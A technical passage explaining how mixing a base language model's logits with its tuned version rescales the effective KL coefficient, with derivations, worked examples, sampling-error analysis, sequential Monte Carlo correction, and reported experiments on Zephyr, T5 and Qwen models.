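
log [ p_demo(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes a reward of this form as a correction to the log-density that is positive for outputs the starting model produces too rarely compared with the target, and negative for those it produces too often. The reward favors quality only to the extent that the demonstrations are better than the starting model's own responses. It also favors any other feature that is more common in the demonstrations, including their length, layout and stock phrases.

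Suppose the starting model gives correct answers 80% of the time and long answers 20% of the time, while 90% of the demonstrations are correct and 70% are long, and the two properties are independent. The log ratio favours a correct answer over an incorrect one by 0.81 and a long answer over a short one by 2.23. Setting λ = 2 raises the share of correct answers from 90% to 95% and the share of long answers from 70% to 96%. Extrapolating a supervised model to improve its answers may therefore mostly make them longer.

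This problem largely disappears if the demonstrations are the starting model's own responses, filtered for quality. If the filter keeps each response with probability a(x, y), the demonstrations are distributed in proportion to π₀ · a. The log ratio is then log a plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so it reflects only how the filter selects responses.

SFT has no β, so λ is an exponent on the whole change from the starting model to the tuned one. If each training prompt has a single demonstration, the training loss is lowest for a model that always gives that response, and that model's log ratio for any other response is minus infinity. Fine-tuning stops well before that, so the log ratio is finite and depends on when training stopped and how the network generalizes. The suitable base model is the checkpoint SFT started from, usually the pretrained model. Mitchell and colleagues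 use such pairs for Vicuna and for Falcon's instruction-tuned models.

### DPO

For a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋, the DPO loss is

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Only the difference between the two log ratios matters. Dividing the probabilities of both responses by ten leaves the loss unchanged, and the freed probability can go to any other response.

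In the three-response example, suppose the only training pair prefers B to A. The optimum for β = 1 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.279, 0.379 and 0.343, which makes B's log ratio 1 higher than A's. A model with probabilities of 0.060, 0.082 and 0.859 has the same difference in log ratios, so its loss is exactly the same. In that model, A and B have lost most of their probability to C, which isn't in the training pair and could be nonsense without changing the loss. At λ = 2, mixing this second model with the base gives C a probability above 0.99.

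Both responses can lose probability because they share the network's parameters. Let g₊ and g₋ be the gradients of their log-probabilities. A small step on the DPO loss changes log π(y₊) in proportion to |g₊|² − g₊·g₋, and log π(y₋) in proportion to g₊·g₋ − |g₋|². For example, if |g₊|² is 1, |g₋|² is 4 and g₊·g₋ is 1.5, the preferred response changes by −0.5 and the rejected one by −2.5. The gap between them grows by 2, which lowers the loss, but the preferred response becomes less likely. This happens when the two responses are similar and the rejected one has a larger gradient, which is common when the model gives it a low probability. Clay and colleagues cite a result by Ren and Sutherland (2025) that methods like DPO tend to concentrate the lost probability on responses that were already likely under the base model.

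More data would remove much of this freedom. The minimum of the loss is π* if enough comparisons link all the responses to one another and the labels follow a fixed reward, with the probability of preferring one response given by σ of the reward difference. But real datasets usually have a few pairs per prompt, each labeled once. The loss for such a pair keeps falling as the gap between the two log ratios grows, so there is no finite optimum, and the gap depends on when training stops. For example, a loss of 0.127 requires a gap of 20 with β = 0.1 and a gap of 40 with β = 0.05. So on the training pairs, a mixture at λ = 2 resembles training at half the β if both runs stop at the same loss. For responses outside the pairs, neither the loss nor β determines the ratio.

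The implied reward also changes throughout training. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes this about its own method, which trains on rankings with a loss related to DPO's. For a DPO-tuned model, the suitable base is the reference model in the loss, usually the SFT checkpoint.

### Several stages in a row

When a model goes through SFT and then preference or reward training, the log ratios of the two stages add up:

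log(π_final/π_pre) = log(π_SFT/π_pre) + log(π_final/π_SFT)

If the base is the pretrained model π_pre, λ multiplies both terms. If it is the SFT checkpoint, λ multiplies only the second term and SFT stays at full strength. Only the SFT base can make changing λ correspond to changing the KL coefficient of the reward training.

The difference is large for behaviour that comes mainly from SFT. Suppose a pretrained model answers a question, rather than continuing the text in some other way, 5% of the time, the SFT checkpoint does so 80% of the time, and the final model 85%. The share of actual answers in each mixture is then:

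| Base model | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 35% | 85% | 99.8% |
| SFT checkpoint | 83% | 85% | 89% |

Someone who wanted weaker preference tuning but used the pretrained model as the base would get a model that fails to answer two out of three questions. The pretrained model is still the right base for rescaling all of the tuning, and it is sometimes the only one available. Mitchell and colleagues pair pretrained Llama 2 with Llama-2-chat, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF, so their log ratio includes the effects of both.

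More training stages give more possible pairs of models. GLM-5 went through SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, for agent tasks and for general use, and finally a distillation stage that used checkpoints from earlier stages as teachers to restore skills that later training had eroded. The log ratio of the finished model to its SFT checkpoint covers all three reinforcement learning stages and the distillation, so no single β describes it. Rescaling only the general stage would require the checkpoints from immediately before and after it.

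Merging specialist models adds the rewards together. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training more than ten specialists, each by fine-tuning and then GRPO, and distilling them into one model π by minimizing a weighted sum of its divergences from the specialists:

w₁ · KL(π‖π₁) + w₂ · KL(π‖π₂) + …

If the weights sum to 1, the exact minimum is proportional to π₁^w₁ · π₂^w₂ · …, which is a geometric mixture. If each specialist were the optimum for a reward rᵢ at coefficient βᵢ, with the same reference, the log ratio of the merged model to that reference would be the weighted sum of the rᵢ/βᵢ. Changing the mixing weight between the reference and the merged model would then scale every specialist's reward by the same factor. DeepSeek fine-tuned each specialist separately before GRPO, so the log ratio to a shared starting point also includes the effect of that fine-tuning. The report also describes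 the merged model as learning from whichever specialist suits the task, so on a mathematics prompt the log ratio may come almost entirely from the mathematics specialist.

The table gives the best base model for each kind of training and how far to trust β/λ.

| Training of the tuned model | Suitable base model | What λ changes | Can β/λ be taken literally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training with a KL penalty and a fixed reference | The reference, usually the SFT checkpoint | The KL coefficient | Yes, near the optimum and with a correct KL gradient; if training stopped early, the true coefficient is higher |
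| Reward training with a reference that changes | The last reference for the final round, or the starting checkpoint for all rounds | The coefficient of the rounds included | Roughly for the final round; over m rounds the starting value is nearer β/m |
| Reward training without a penalty | The starting checkpoint | The effective length of training | No; there is no β, and 1/(ηk) is an idealization |
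| SFT | The checkpoint before SFT, usually the pretrained model | The whole shift towards the demonstrations, including style and length | No; there is no β |
| DPO | The reference in the loss, usually the SFT checkpoint | The gaps within training pairs, and unconstrained changes elsewhere | Only loosely, and only for responses like those in the pairs |
| Several stages | The checkpoint before the first stage to be rescaled | Every stage after that checkpoint | Only if the pair spans a single KL-penalized stage |
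| Merged specialists | The last checkpoint that all the specialists share | All the specialists' tuning at once | No; each specialist may have its own β or none |

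## Sampling the mixture token by token, and the error this causes

The theory calls for sampling from the sequence-level mixture of the two models, but we can't do this directly because its normalizing sum runs over every possible response. Liu and colleagues instead mix the two models' next-token probabilities and normalize at every step. This token-level mixture is easy to sample, but it generally differs from the sequence-level mixture unless λ is 0 or 1.

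### The procedure

1. Run both models on the same prompt and the same tokens written so far. This gives two logits for every token in the vocabulary, t from the tuned model and b from the base model.
2. Compute λt + (1 − λ)b for every token.
3. Apply the softmax function to the results and draw a token from the probabilities.
4. Append the token and repeat until the model draws the token that ends the response.

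To see why this gives the geometric mixture, write the softmax probabilities of token i as exp(bᵢ)/B for the base model and exp(tᵢ)/T for the tuned one, where B and T are the softmax sums. Raising them to the powers 1 − λ and λ and multiplying gives

exp( λtᵢ + (1 − λ)bᵢ ) / (T^λ · B^(1−λ))

The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when we normalize, which leaves the softmax of the mixed logits.

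Suppose there are three tokens, with base logits of 2, 1 and 0 and tuned logits of 1, 2 and 0. Tuning has raised the probability of the second token from 0.24 to 0.67. At λ = 2 the mixed logits are 0, 3 and 0, so the second token has a probability of 0.91. At λ = 0.5 they are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so the first two tokens each have a probability of 0.45.

Both models must use the same vocabulary in the same order, as a base model and its tuned version nearly always do. They must also be given the same prompt, including any formatting that marks the user's turn, because the formula for the optimum compares the two models on the same x.

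Liu and colleagues say that sampling from the mixture takes twice the time and memory of ordinary generation. For two models with 7 billion parameters each, the parameters alone take about 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. In a demonstration with the SFT and DPO checkpoints of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, they loaded both at 4 bits per parameter, which takes about 7 gigabytes.

Token-level mixing can more than double the time needed to generate a response. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, timed it on a task of writing structured data. Each pair was one model run with two different prompts. Llama-3.1-8B took 0.33 seconds per response alone and 1.93 seconds as a pair, and Qwen2.5-7B took 0.27 and 2.19 seconds. Running a model twice explains only a factor of two. Much of the rest probably comes from their set-up, in which one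 processor collected the predictions of models running on two others. Speculative decoding, where a faster model drafts several tokens for a slower one to check, can recover some of the lost time.

### A two-step example

In a simple example, each response has two tokens, β = 1, and the base model gives even odds at every choice. The first token is either a or b. After a, both second tokens lead to a reward of 1. After b, one leads to a reward of 2 and the other to 0. The average reward under the base model is therefore 1 after either first token.

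The optimal policy weights each branch by its average of exp(r), which is 2.718 for a and (e² + 1)/2 = 4.195 for b. So the tuned model picks b with probability 0.607. Branch b is more likely because, after b, the tuned model picks the token with reward 2 with probability 0.881.

Halving the KL coefficient means setting λ = 2. The exact mixture then weights the branches by their averages of exp(2r), which are 7.39 and 27.80, so it picks b with probability 0.790. The token-level mixture squares the tuned model's odds of 1.54 to 1 and gets 2.38 to 1, so it picks b with probability 0.704.

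| λ | KL coefficient | Exact probability of b | Token-level probability of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.530 | 0.554 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.607 | 0.607 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.790 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.987 | 0.897 |

The whole error is in the first token. After b, both mixtures at λ = 2 give the better second token the same probability, 0.982, because no further choices follow it.

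The tuned model's probability for b depends on how well that model would continue from b. A model trained at half the coefficient would continue better, picking the good token 98% of the time rather than 88%, so its expected reward after b is higher. The token-level mixture also picks the good token 98% of the time at the second step, but its probability for b at the first step doesn't account for this improvement. At λ = 0.5 the error is reversed. The mixture picks the good token less often after b than the tuned model would, but its probability for b is set almost as if it picked the good token just as often.

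In this example, sampling token by token causes only a small loss. At λ = 2, the expected reward is 1.68 for the token-level mixture and 1.76 for the exact one. The gap is smaller on the full objective with a KL coefficient of 0.5, where the values are 1.424 and 1.434, because the token-level mixture also stays closer to the base model.

### Why later choices matter

*Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) derives the optimum in next-token form, which makes the error easy to locate. The paper shows that the optimal model adds a correction to each of the base model's logits. For a KL coefficient of β/λ, the correction for a candidate token is

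log E[ exp(λr/β) ]

where the average runs over the ways the base model might finish the response after that token. The tuned model has the same correction with λ = 1. When we mix logits, we multiply the tuned model's correction by λ, which gives

λ · log E[ exp(r/β) ]

The exact mixture thus uses the average of a power, while the token-level mixture uses the power of an average. The two are equal if every continuation after the token earns the same reward. If rewards vary, the exact correction is larger than the token-level one when λ is above 1 and smaller when λ is between 0 and 1. In the example at λ = 2, both corrections for a are 2, but for b the exact correction is 3.33 and the token-level one is 2.87.

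When the rewards vary only a little relative to β, the difference is about λ(λ − 1)/2 times the variance of r/β among the continuations, so it grows roughly with the square of λ once λ is well above 1. A difference that is the same for every candidate token cancels in the softmax. The token-level mixture is inaccurate when the reward varies more among the continuations of some candidates than others.

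This problem is better known from work on a single model. If the base model gives every token the same probability, as in the example, its logits have no effect on the mixture. The sequence-level mixture becomes the tuned model's whole-response probability raised to the power λ and normalized, which is called the power distribution. The token-level mixture becomes ordinary sampling at temperature 1/λ. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) calls it a common misconception that the two are the same. The power distribution favours tokens with a few very likely continuations, while low-temperature sampling favours tokens with many unlikely ones.

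Many image generators have the same problem because they use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the difference between a model's predictions with and without the text prompt at each step from noise to image. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) shows that applying such a tilt at a noisy step differs from applying it to the finished image, again because the first raises an average to a power, while the second averages values already raised to that power.

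### The missing weight

We can calculate the error for any given response without knowing the reward. At each step, the token-level mixture divides by a normalizer, which depends on the tokens written so far:

Z_t = Σ_v π_base(v|x, y_<t)^(1−λ) · π_tuned(v|x, y_<t)^λ

Here v runs over the vocabulary. Multiplying the token probabilities along a response gives

token-level probability of y = π_base(y|x)^(1−λ) · π_tuned(y|x)^λ / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_n)

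The numerator is the exact mixture's probability before normalization. We can therefore get the exact mixture from the token-level one by multiplying each response's probability by the product of its normalizers and then normalizing once over all responses. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses this argument to prove that temperature sampling differs from the power distribution. The two agree only if the product of normalizers is the same for every response.

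In the example at λ = 2, the first normalizer is 1.046 for every response. The second is 1 after a, where the two models agree, and 1.580 after b, where they disagree. Multiplying the token-level odds of b, 2.38 to 1, by 1.580 gives 3.76 to 1, which corresponds to the exact probability of 0.790.

Each normalizer measures how much the two models disagree about the next token:

Z_t = exp( (λ − 1) · D_λ(π_tuned‖π_base) )

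D_λ is the Rényi divergence of order λ, which approaches KL divergence as λ approaches 1. *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (2025) defines it as 1/(λ − 1) times the logarithm of the sum above and uses it for the corresponding gap in image generators. Because the divergence is never negative, Z_t is at least 1 when λ is above 1 and at most 1 when λ is between 0 and 1. The divergence also never decreases as λ increases, so the logarithm of Z_t grows at least in proportion to λ − 1.

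This makes the error depend on response length. Suppose the divergence at λ = 2 is 0.02 at every step. The missing weight is then e² for a response of 100 tokens and e⁶, about 55 times as much, for one of 300 tokens. So if the models disagree equally at each step, the token-level mixture produces long responses less often than the exact mixture when λ is above 1, and more often when λ is below 1.

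The weights also provide a check on the approximation. If we generate a batch of responses from the token-level mixture and record the product of normalizers for each, the KL divergence of the token-level mixture from the exact one is

log(average weight) − average(log weight)

In the example at λ = 2 this is 0.020. The check needs no extra runs of either model, because Z_t can be computed from the logits already available. With long responses, however, a few rare, very large weights can dominate the average. A small batch will usually miss them and make the approximation look better than it is.

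### Correcting the error with sequential Monte Carlo

The same weights can correct the samples. The simplest method is importance sampling, in which we generate many responses from the token-level mixture and then choose one with probability proportional to its weight. In the example at λ = 2, about 704 of 1,000 samples start with b and 296 with a. After weighting, the samples that start with b have 79% of the total weight, which is the correct share.

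Importance sampling fails when the weights are very uneven. If their logarithms are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, 100 samples are about as informative as 37 equally weighted ones. With a standard deviation of 2, they are about as informative as two. Chan and colleagues cite a result that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the exact distribution from the one we sample.

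Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) reduces the waste by using the weights while the responses are still unfinished. It works as follows for a mixture:

1. Start several empty responses, called particles, each with a weight of 1.
2. For each particle, run both models, compute Z_t, draw a token from the token-level mixture and multiply the particle's weight by Z_t.
3. If the weights have become too uneven, draw a new set of particles from the current ones in proportion to their weights, and make the weights equal again. This copies promising particles and drops weak ones.
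4. When every particle is finished, choose one in proportion to its weight.

As the number of particles grows, the distribution of the chosen response gets closer to the exact mixture. With a single particle, the procedure is the same as uncorrected token-level sampling.

In *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) used this method to make models obey constraints such as the grammar of a programming language. They call the two distributions the local and the global product. Local sampling would be exact if each unfinished response's score were its expected final score, but that is usually impossible to compute. On tasks including Python code and database queries, they found that weight correction improved accuracy and that the methods whose output was closest to the global product performed best.

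Chan and colleagues applied SMC to combinations of language models. To show why this might matter, they multiplied GPT-2's probabilities under the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find people who are both. Token-level multiplication overrated endings such as "a great guy", which begins with words that suit either prompt, and underrated "Carl Sagan". They then scored 200 endings with a prompt that named both professions explicitly. Those scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-string product and 0.090 with the token-level product. This test used a single pair of prompts, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how large the error usually is.

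Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, with ten particles. They combined either one model under two prompts or two models under one prompt, and tested several ways of combining them, including ordinary averages and the geometric mixture with equal exponents (λ = 0.5). They measured how much probability each combination gave to correct answers on five tasks.

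An ordinary average can't beat the better of its two members on this measure, since its accuracy is the average of theirs. A geometric mixture can, because it concentrates on answers to which both members assign high probability. When the two members were the same model with different prompts, the corrected mixture beat the better prompt in 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Llama's accuracy at writing database queries rose from 36.9% to 41.9%. But all three models did worse than their better prompt on a multiple-choice knowledge test, and Qwen fell from 84.8% to 77.2% on school mathematics.

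With Phi-4 on a word-sorting task, correcting the sampling raised the geometric mixture's score from 26.2%, the same as the better prompt's, to 28.5%. In general, most of the gain in accuracy came from the first few particles, and using more than ten made little difference. In another test, which used the minimum of the two probabilities instead of the geometric mixture, switching off step 3 changed accuracy by at most 0.8 points. Chan and colleagues conclude that the improvement came mainly from the weights rather than from copying and dropping particles.

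In the timing test, SMC with ten particles took 4.6 to 4.9 seconds per response, a little over twice as long as the uncorrected mixture. With 75 particles, it took 20 to 26 seconds.

Other work casts doubt on whether the correction is worth the extra computation. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) multiplies a model's answer probabilities across several lines of reasoning, normalizing at each token. Weighting the particles to correct the resulting error mostly changed how the answers were worded, not how well the model did the task, so the paper leaves the weights out. For the power distribution, *Power-SMC* (2026) derives an exact weight for every step, but SMC is guaranteed to reproduce the distribution only in the limit of many particles. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that SMC and related samplers do not reproduce it accurately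 with a realistic amount of computation.

None of these experiments mixed a base model with its own tuned version, and Chan and colleagues tested only equal exponents. At λ = 0.5 on short answers, the two models may disagree so little that there is little to correct. At λ = 5 on long answers, the weights can vary so much that ten particles are too few. The correction is most likely to help between these extremes, and the spread of the weights in a trial batch gives some indication of which case applies to a given pair of models.

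### Models with different tokenizers

Mixing logits requires the two models to share a vocabulary. Models from different developers usually divide text into tokens differently. For example, one model may represent "unhappy" as a single token while the other splits it into "un" and "happy". The same token number therefore usually stands for different text in each vocabulary.

Chan and colleagues solve this by converting both models' predictions to bytes, the units in which computers store text. A model's probability for a string of bytes is the sum of its probabilities for all the token sequences that spell the string. These sums give the probability of each next byte, and since there are only 256 possible bytes, any two models can be mixed this way. Summing over every token sequence would take too long, so they keep only the 20 most promising sequences at a time and discard very unlikely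 ones.

They found similar gains for pairs of different models and pairs of prompts. The geometric mixture also beat two earlier methods that match up the vocabularies and then average the probabilities. However, the models in these tests differed a lot in accuracy, and those methods were already known to do badly in such cases.

The byte-level version is slow because a token usually spans several bytes and every byte is a separate step. With ten particles, it took 76 to 155 seconds per response. The extra steps also add normalizers, so mixing the same two models byte by byte without correcting the weights gives a different distribution from mixing them token by token. A tuned model normally keeps its base model's tokenizer, so there is no reason to work in bytes when changing the KL coefficient of a single model.

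### Temperature and top-p

Most software for running language models has settings that make the output more or less predictable. One of them, temperature, divides every logit by τ before the softmax. This resembles λ, which also scales logits, but temperature does not use the base model.

Applied to the optimum π*, a temperature of τ gives probabilities proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(1/τ) · exp( r(x, y)/(τβ) )

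if we treat each response as a single token. This changes the KL coefficient to τβ but also raises the reference model to the power 1/τ. Here are both settings applied to the earlier example, in which responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2:

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Tuned | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 |
| Mixture, λ = 2 | 0.072 | 0.268 | 0.660 |
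| Tuned, τ = 0.5 | 0.229 | 0.423 | 0.348 |
| Mixture, λ = 0.5 | 0.439 | 0.362 | 0.199 |
| Tuned, τ = 2 | 0.305 | 0.356 | 0.339 |

Increasing λ favours C, the response with the highest reward, and a very large λ makes the model always answer C. Lowering the temperature τ favours B, the tuned model's most likely response, and as τ approaches zero the model always answers B. B is the most likely partly because the base model already gave it a higher probability than C. A small λ brings back the base model, while a high temperature makes all three responses equally likely, which over a real vocabulary would produce gibberish.

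Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, derive how sharpening changes the average of any property of the responses. As the exponent on a whole-response distribution increases, the average changes at a rate equal to the property's covariance with the response's log-probability. When λ increases, the relevant covariance is with the reward instead. They also tested eight ways of generating text on six benchmarks and found that settings that produced more probable responses did not reliably produce more correct ones, so lowering the temperature cannot replace further tuning.

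Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p and discards the rest, and top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Neither corresponds to any value of β. With a finite reward and a positive β, a token's probability never falls to zero if the base model gives it a nonzero probability. Truncation also leaves the ratios between the remaining tokens' probabilities unchanged.

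We can combine all of these settings with a mixture. In the Zephyr demonstration, Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, k = 50 and p = 0.95. At that temperature and λ = 2, the exponents are 2.86 on the tuned model and −1.43 on the base model. They add up to 1.43 rather than 1, so the samples do not come from the optimum at β/2. The samples still reasonably approximate those from a model retrained at β/2, as long as we would also sample from that model at a temperature of 0.7.

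When λ is above 1, the order of truncation and mixing matters. Suppose a token has probability 10⁻⁸ under the base model and 10⁻⁵ under the tuned one, and all other tokens have the same probabilities under both. At λ = 2 the token's weight before normalization is only 0.01, but at λ = 3 it is 10, which gives the token a probability of about 91%. Even the tuned model would sample this token only about once in 100,000 tries, and at such low probabilities the ratio between the two models may be mostly noise. Applying top-p to the mixture would keep the token, since it is now the most likely one. Restricting the mixture to tokens that pass top-p under the tuned model would exclude it, but would also exclude any rare token that a smaller β would really have favoured.

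## Finding a good KL coefficient without retraining

With token-level sampling, a developer who has trained one model can try other KL coefficients by generating text instead of training again. Liu and colleagues call this decoding-time realignment. They don't expect the mixture to match a retrained model perfectly. It only needs to score similarly enough that a λ that works well in the mixture points to a β that would work well in training.

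### Train once, then vary λ

1. Train a model at one coefficient β and keep the checkpoint that training started from.
2. Choose a set of validation prompts and a way to score the responses.
3. Generate responses from the mixture at several values of λ and score them.
4. Deploy the mixture at the best λ, or retrain at β/λ for the one or two most promising values.

Deploying the mixture lets λ differ between users or tasks, while retraining avoids the cost of running two models.

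The longer a training run takes, the more time this method saves. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie et al., 2025) reports that repeating DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning takes at least 70,000 A100 GPU-hours, even with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. At 70,000 hours per run, training at six coefficients would take 420,000 hours, while training once, sweeping λ and retraining once would take 140,000 hours plus the time to generate the responses.

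### A test with a known reward

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on a task with a simple, explicit reward. They fine-tuned T5-small, a 60-million-parameter model, to summarize news articles, then trained it with PPO at β = 0.1. The reward was 0 for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens and −1 for all others. For comparison, they trained separate models at other values of β. The reward rose with λ to comparable levels in the mixtures and the retrained models, and the spread of summary lengths was similar.

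Because the reward is known, we can also calculate the exact optimum, which multiplies the odds of a rewarded length by exp(λ/β). At λ = 1, this factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the base model wrote a summary of the right length 5% of the time, the optimum would do so 39% of the time at λ = 0.25, 89% at λ = 0.5 and 99.9% at λ = 1, so almost all of the change happens below λ = 1. Liu and colleagues compared the mixture with retrained models rather than with this calculation, so their experiment shows that the two approximations agree but doesn't establish that either is close to the optimum.

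The same experiment shows why the training reward is a poor guide for choosing λ. A model can earn the full length reward by copying the article and stopping after 45 tokens. When Google's PaLM 2 compared the summaries with those of the SFT model, both the mixtures and the retrained models did worse as λ increased.

### Summarizing Reddit posts

The main experiment used a more realistic reward. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned T5-Large, with about 770 million parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. They trained a second T5-Large as a reward model on human preferences, then tuned the first against it with a policy gradient method at β = 0.1. They tested six mixing weights:

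| λ | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

For each of 1,000 test posts, PaLM 2 chose the better of two summaries, shown in random order. It compared the mixtures and the retrained models with the SFT model, the original tuned model and each other. Some mixtures with λ above 1 beat the original tuned model, which suggested that β = 0.1 was too large, and retraining confirmed this. The mixtures' win rates generally agreed with those of the retrained models, even above λ = 1.

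With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. The experiment can therefore show that one region of λ is better than another, but it can't reliably tell neighbouring values apart.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with DPO, also at β = 0.1. Scores for the mixtures and the retrained models were again correlated, but the better values of λ were below 1, so β = 0.1 was too small for DPO, although it had been too large for the previous training method on the same task. A developer who switches methods therefore has to run the sweep again.

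They also measured the models' pairwise accuracy on summaries that people had already ranked. This is the share of pairs in which a model assigns the preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token. The mixture and the retrained models were close at small λ, but the gap widened as λ increased. So models with similar win rates can still assign quite different probabilities to the same text, because a win rate depends only on the responses a model tends to write, while pairwise accuracy also covers responses it might rarely produce.

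### What goes wrong at large λ

The failures are clearest in examples of generated text. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a PaLM 2 model to rewrite a list of arguments for and against a position as prose, without adding claims. They trained the reward model, which detected added claims, on 723 examples and ran reinforcement learning on only 60, with β = 0.1.

For one prompt, about student debt, the response at λ = 0.011 included a claim about low-income borrowers that was not among the given arguments. At λ = 2, the response contained only those arguments, in readable prose. At λ = 5, it copied the arguments word for word and put "301" and "text20" between them. Liu and colleagues present this as an illustration and give no overall rate of hallucination.

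The copying and the stray text probably have different causes. Copying is a sure way to avoid adding claims, so a model trained at a very small β might well learn to do it, in which case the mixture would have correctly predicted the problem. The reward seems less likely to favour "text20", which looks more like an error in the log ratio that a large λ has amplified. The experiment has no retrained model against which to check these explanations.

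Zephyr-7B shows a similar progression when asked how to make a fake credit card. The SFT model gives instructions. At λ = 1/6, the response expresses disapproval but still gives a general overview, and at λ = 1 it strongly advises against the idea. At λ = 10 it still refuses, but it runs words together and capitalizes others at random. Lowering λ to recover some of the base model's ability can therefore weaken refusals.

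Even a small difference between the models can ruin the text at large λ. Suppose a wrong token has a probability of 0.1% under the base model and 0.2% under the tuned one, while the other tokens keep their relative probabilities. The mixture picks the wrong token 0.4% of the time at λ = 2, 3% at λ = 5 and 51% at λ = 10. A model trained at β/10 should also favour the token if the doubling reflects a real difference in reward, but not if the doubling is a side effect of training.

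### Choosing a coefficient for Zephyr

Liu and colleagues carried out the whole procedure, including the final retraining, with Zephyr-7B, which was originally trained with DPO at β = 0.1. They tested λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 on MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions in eight subject areas, with GPT-4 scoring the answers from 1 to 10.

The MT-Bench score was close to its maximum at λ = 1, so there was no reason to change β based on that score alone. But the score was nearly as high at λ = 0.5, and preference tuning often harms mathematical ability. Liu and colleagues guessed that a model closer to the SFT checkpoint would be better at mathematics and almost as good at chat, and retrained Zephyr at β = 0.2 to test this. The retrained model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA, which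 tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. It also shows the average over six benchmarks, including these two.

| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 36.47 | 43.58 | 59.78 |
| Original, β = 0.1 | 12.74 | 57.45 | 59.23 |
| Retrained, β = 0.2 | 30.02 | 54.72 | 61.55 |

The retrained model recovered 73% of the lost GSM8K accuracy and kept 80% of the gain on TruthfulQA. This is the paper's best practical result, since finding a better balance took only one extra training run. But Liu and colleagues report the mathematics gain only for the retrained model, not for the mixture. The sweep showed where a larger β would preserve chat quality, while the expectation that mathematics would improve came from general knowledge about preference tuning.

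### Newer language models

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, measured mathematics in the mixture itself. They inserted one extra layer at the bottom of an SFT model, trained only that layer with DPO, and mixed the logits computed with and without it. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, with another language model judging the chat benchmarks (Arena-Hard and MT-Bench), were:

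| λ | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.30 | 7.43 | 7.01 | 82.22 | 56.37 |
| 0.5 | 30.50 | 8.17 | 7.53 | 77.75 | 57.26 |
| 1 | 45.10 | 8.21 | 6.70 | 72.71 | 58.44 |
| 1.5 | 50.80 | 8.48 | 5.94 | 68.99 | 59.59 |
| 2 | 50.30 | 8.51 | 5.58 | 65.50 | 61.05 |

At λ = 0.5, the mixture recovered about half of the mathematical ability lost in tuning, which is consistent with Liu and colleagues' guess about Zephyr. The best λ depends on the measure, and is 0 for GSM8K, 0.5 for the second turn of a conversation, 1.5 for Arena-Hard and 2 for the other two measures. A developer who looked only at first-turn answers would choose λ = 2 and get a model that handles follow-up questions badly.

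Zhu and colleagues attribute the second-turn decline to the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. When they trained the SFT model for another epoch on longer conversations, the second-turn score at λ = 2 rose to 7.06. Using λ = 2 for the first answer and 0.3 for the second also helped, giving a second-turn score of 7.71.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues also tested λ = 2 with fully tuned DPO models. Every reported chat score improved for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. Qwen's Arena-Hard score rose from 45.5 to 58.0. Its second-turn score rose from 7.80 to 8.28, although the one-layer version had done badly on the second turn at the same λ. So whether extrapolation works depends on the tuned model as well as on λ.

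Results were worse for the smaller models. Every score fell for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and only Arena-Hard improved for Llama 3.2-3B. The paper prints the same pair of AlpacaEval scores for both models at λ = 2, which may be a copying error, so the other benchmarks are safer evidence. The difference may come from the KL coefficients used in training rather than from model size. The DPO scores match those in *Adding Alignment Control*, which lists coefficients of 0.001 and 0.005 for the two small models and 0.01 for the larger ones. Setting λ = 2 therefore gave the small models lower effective coefficients than the larger ones.

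Zhu and colleagues also used a mixture to control the length of a model's reasoning. They mixed a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model with a version fine-tuned to answer briefly. Negative values of λ, which move the mixture away from the brief version, raised accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks by nearly 4% on average. Because the tuning was supervised, λ doesn't correspond to a KL coefficient here.

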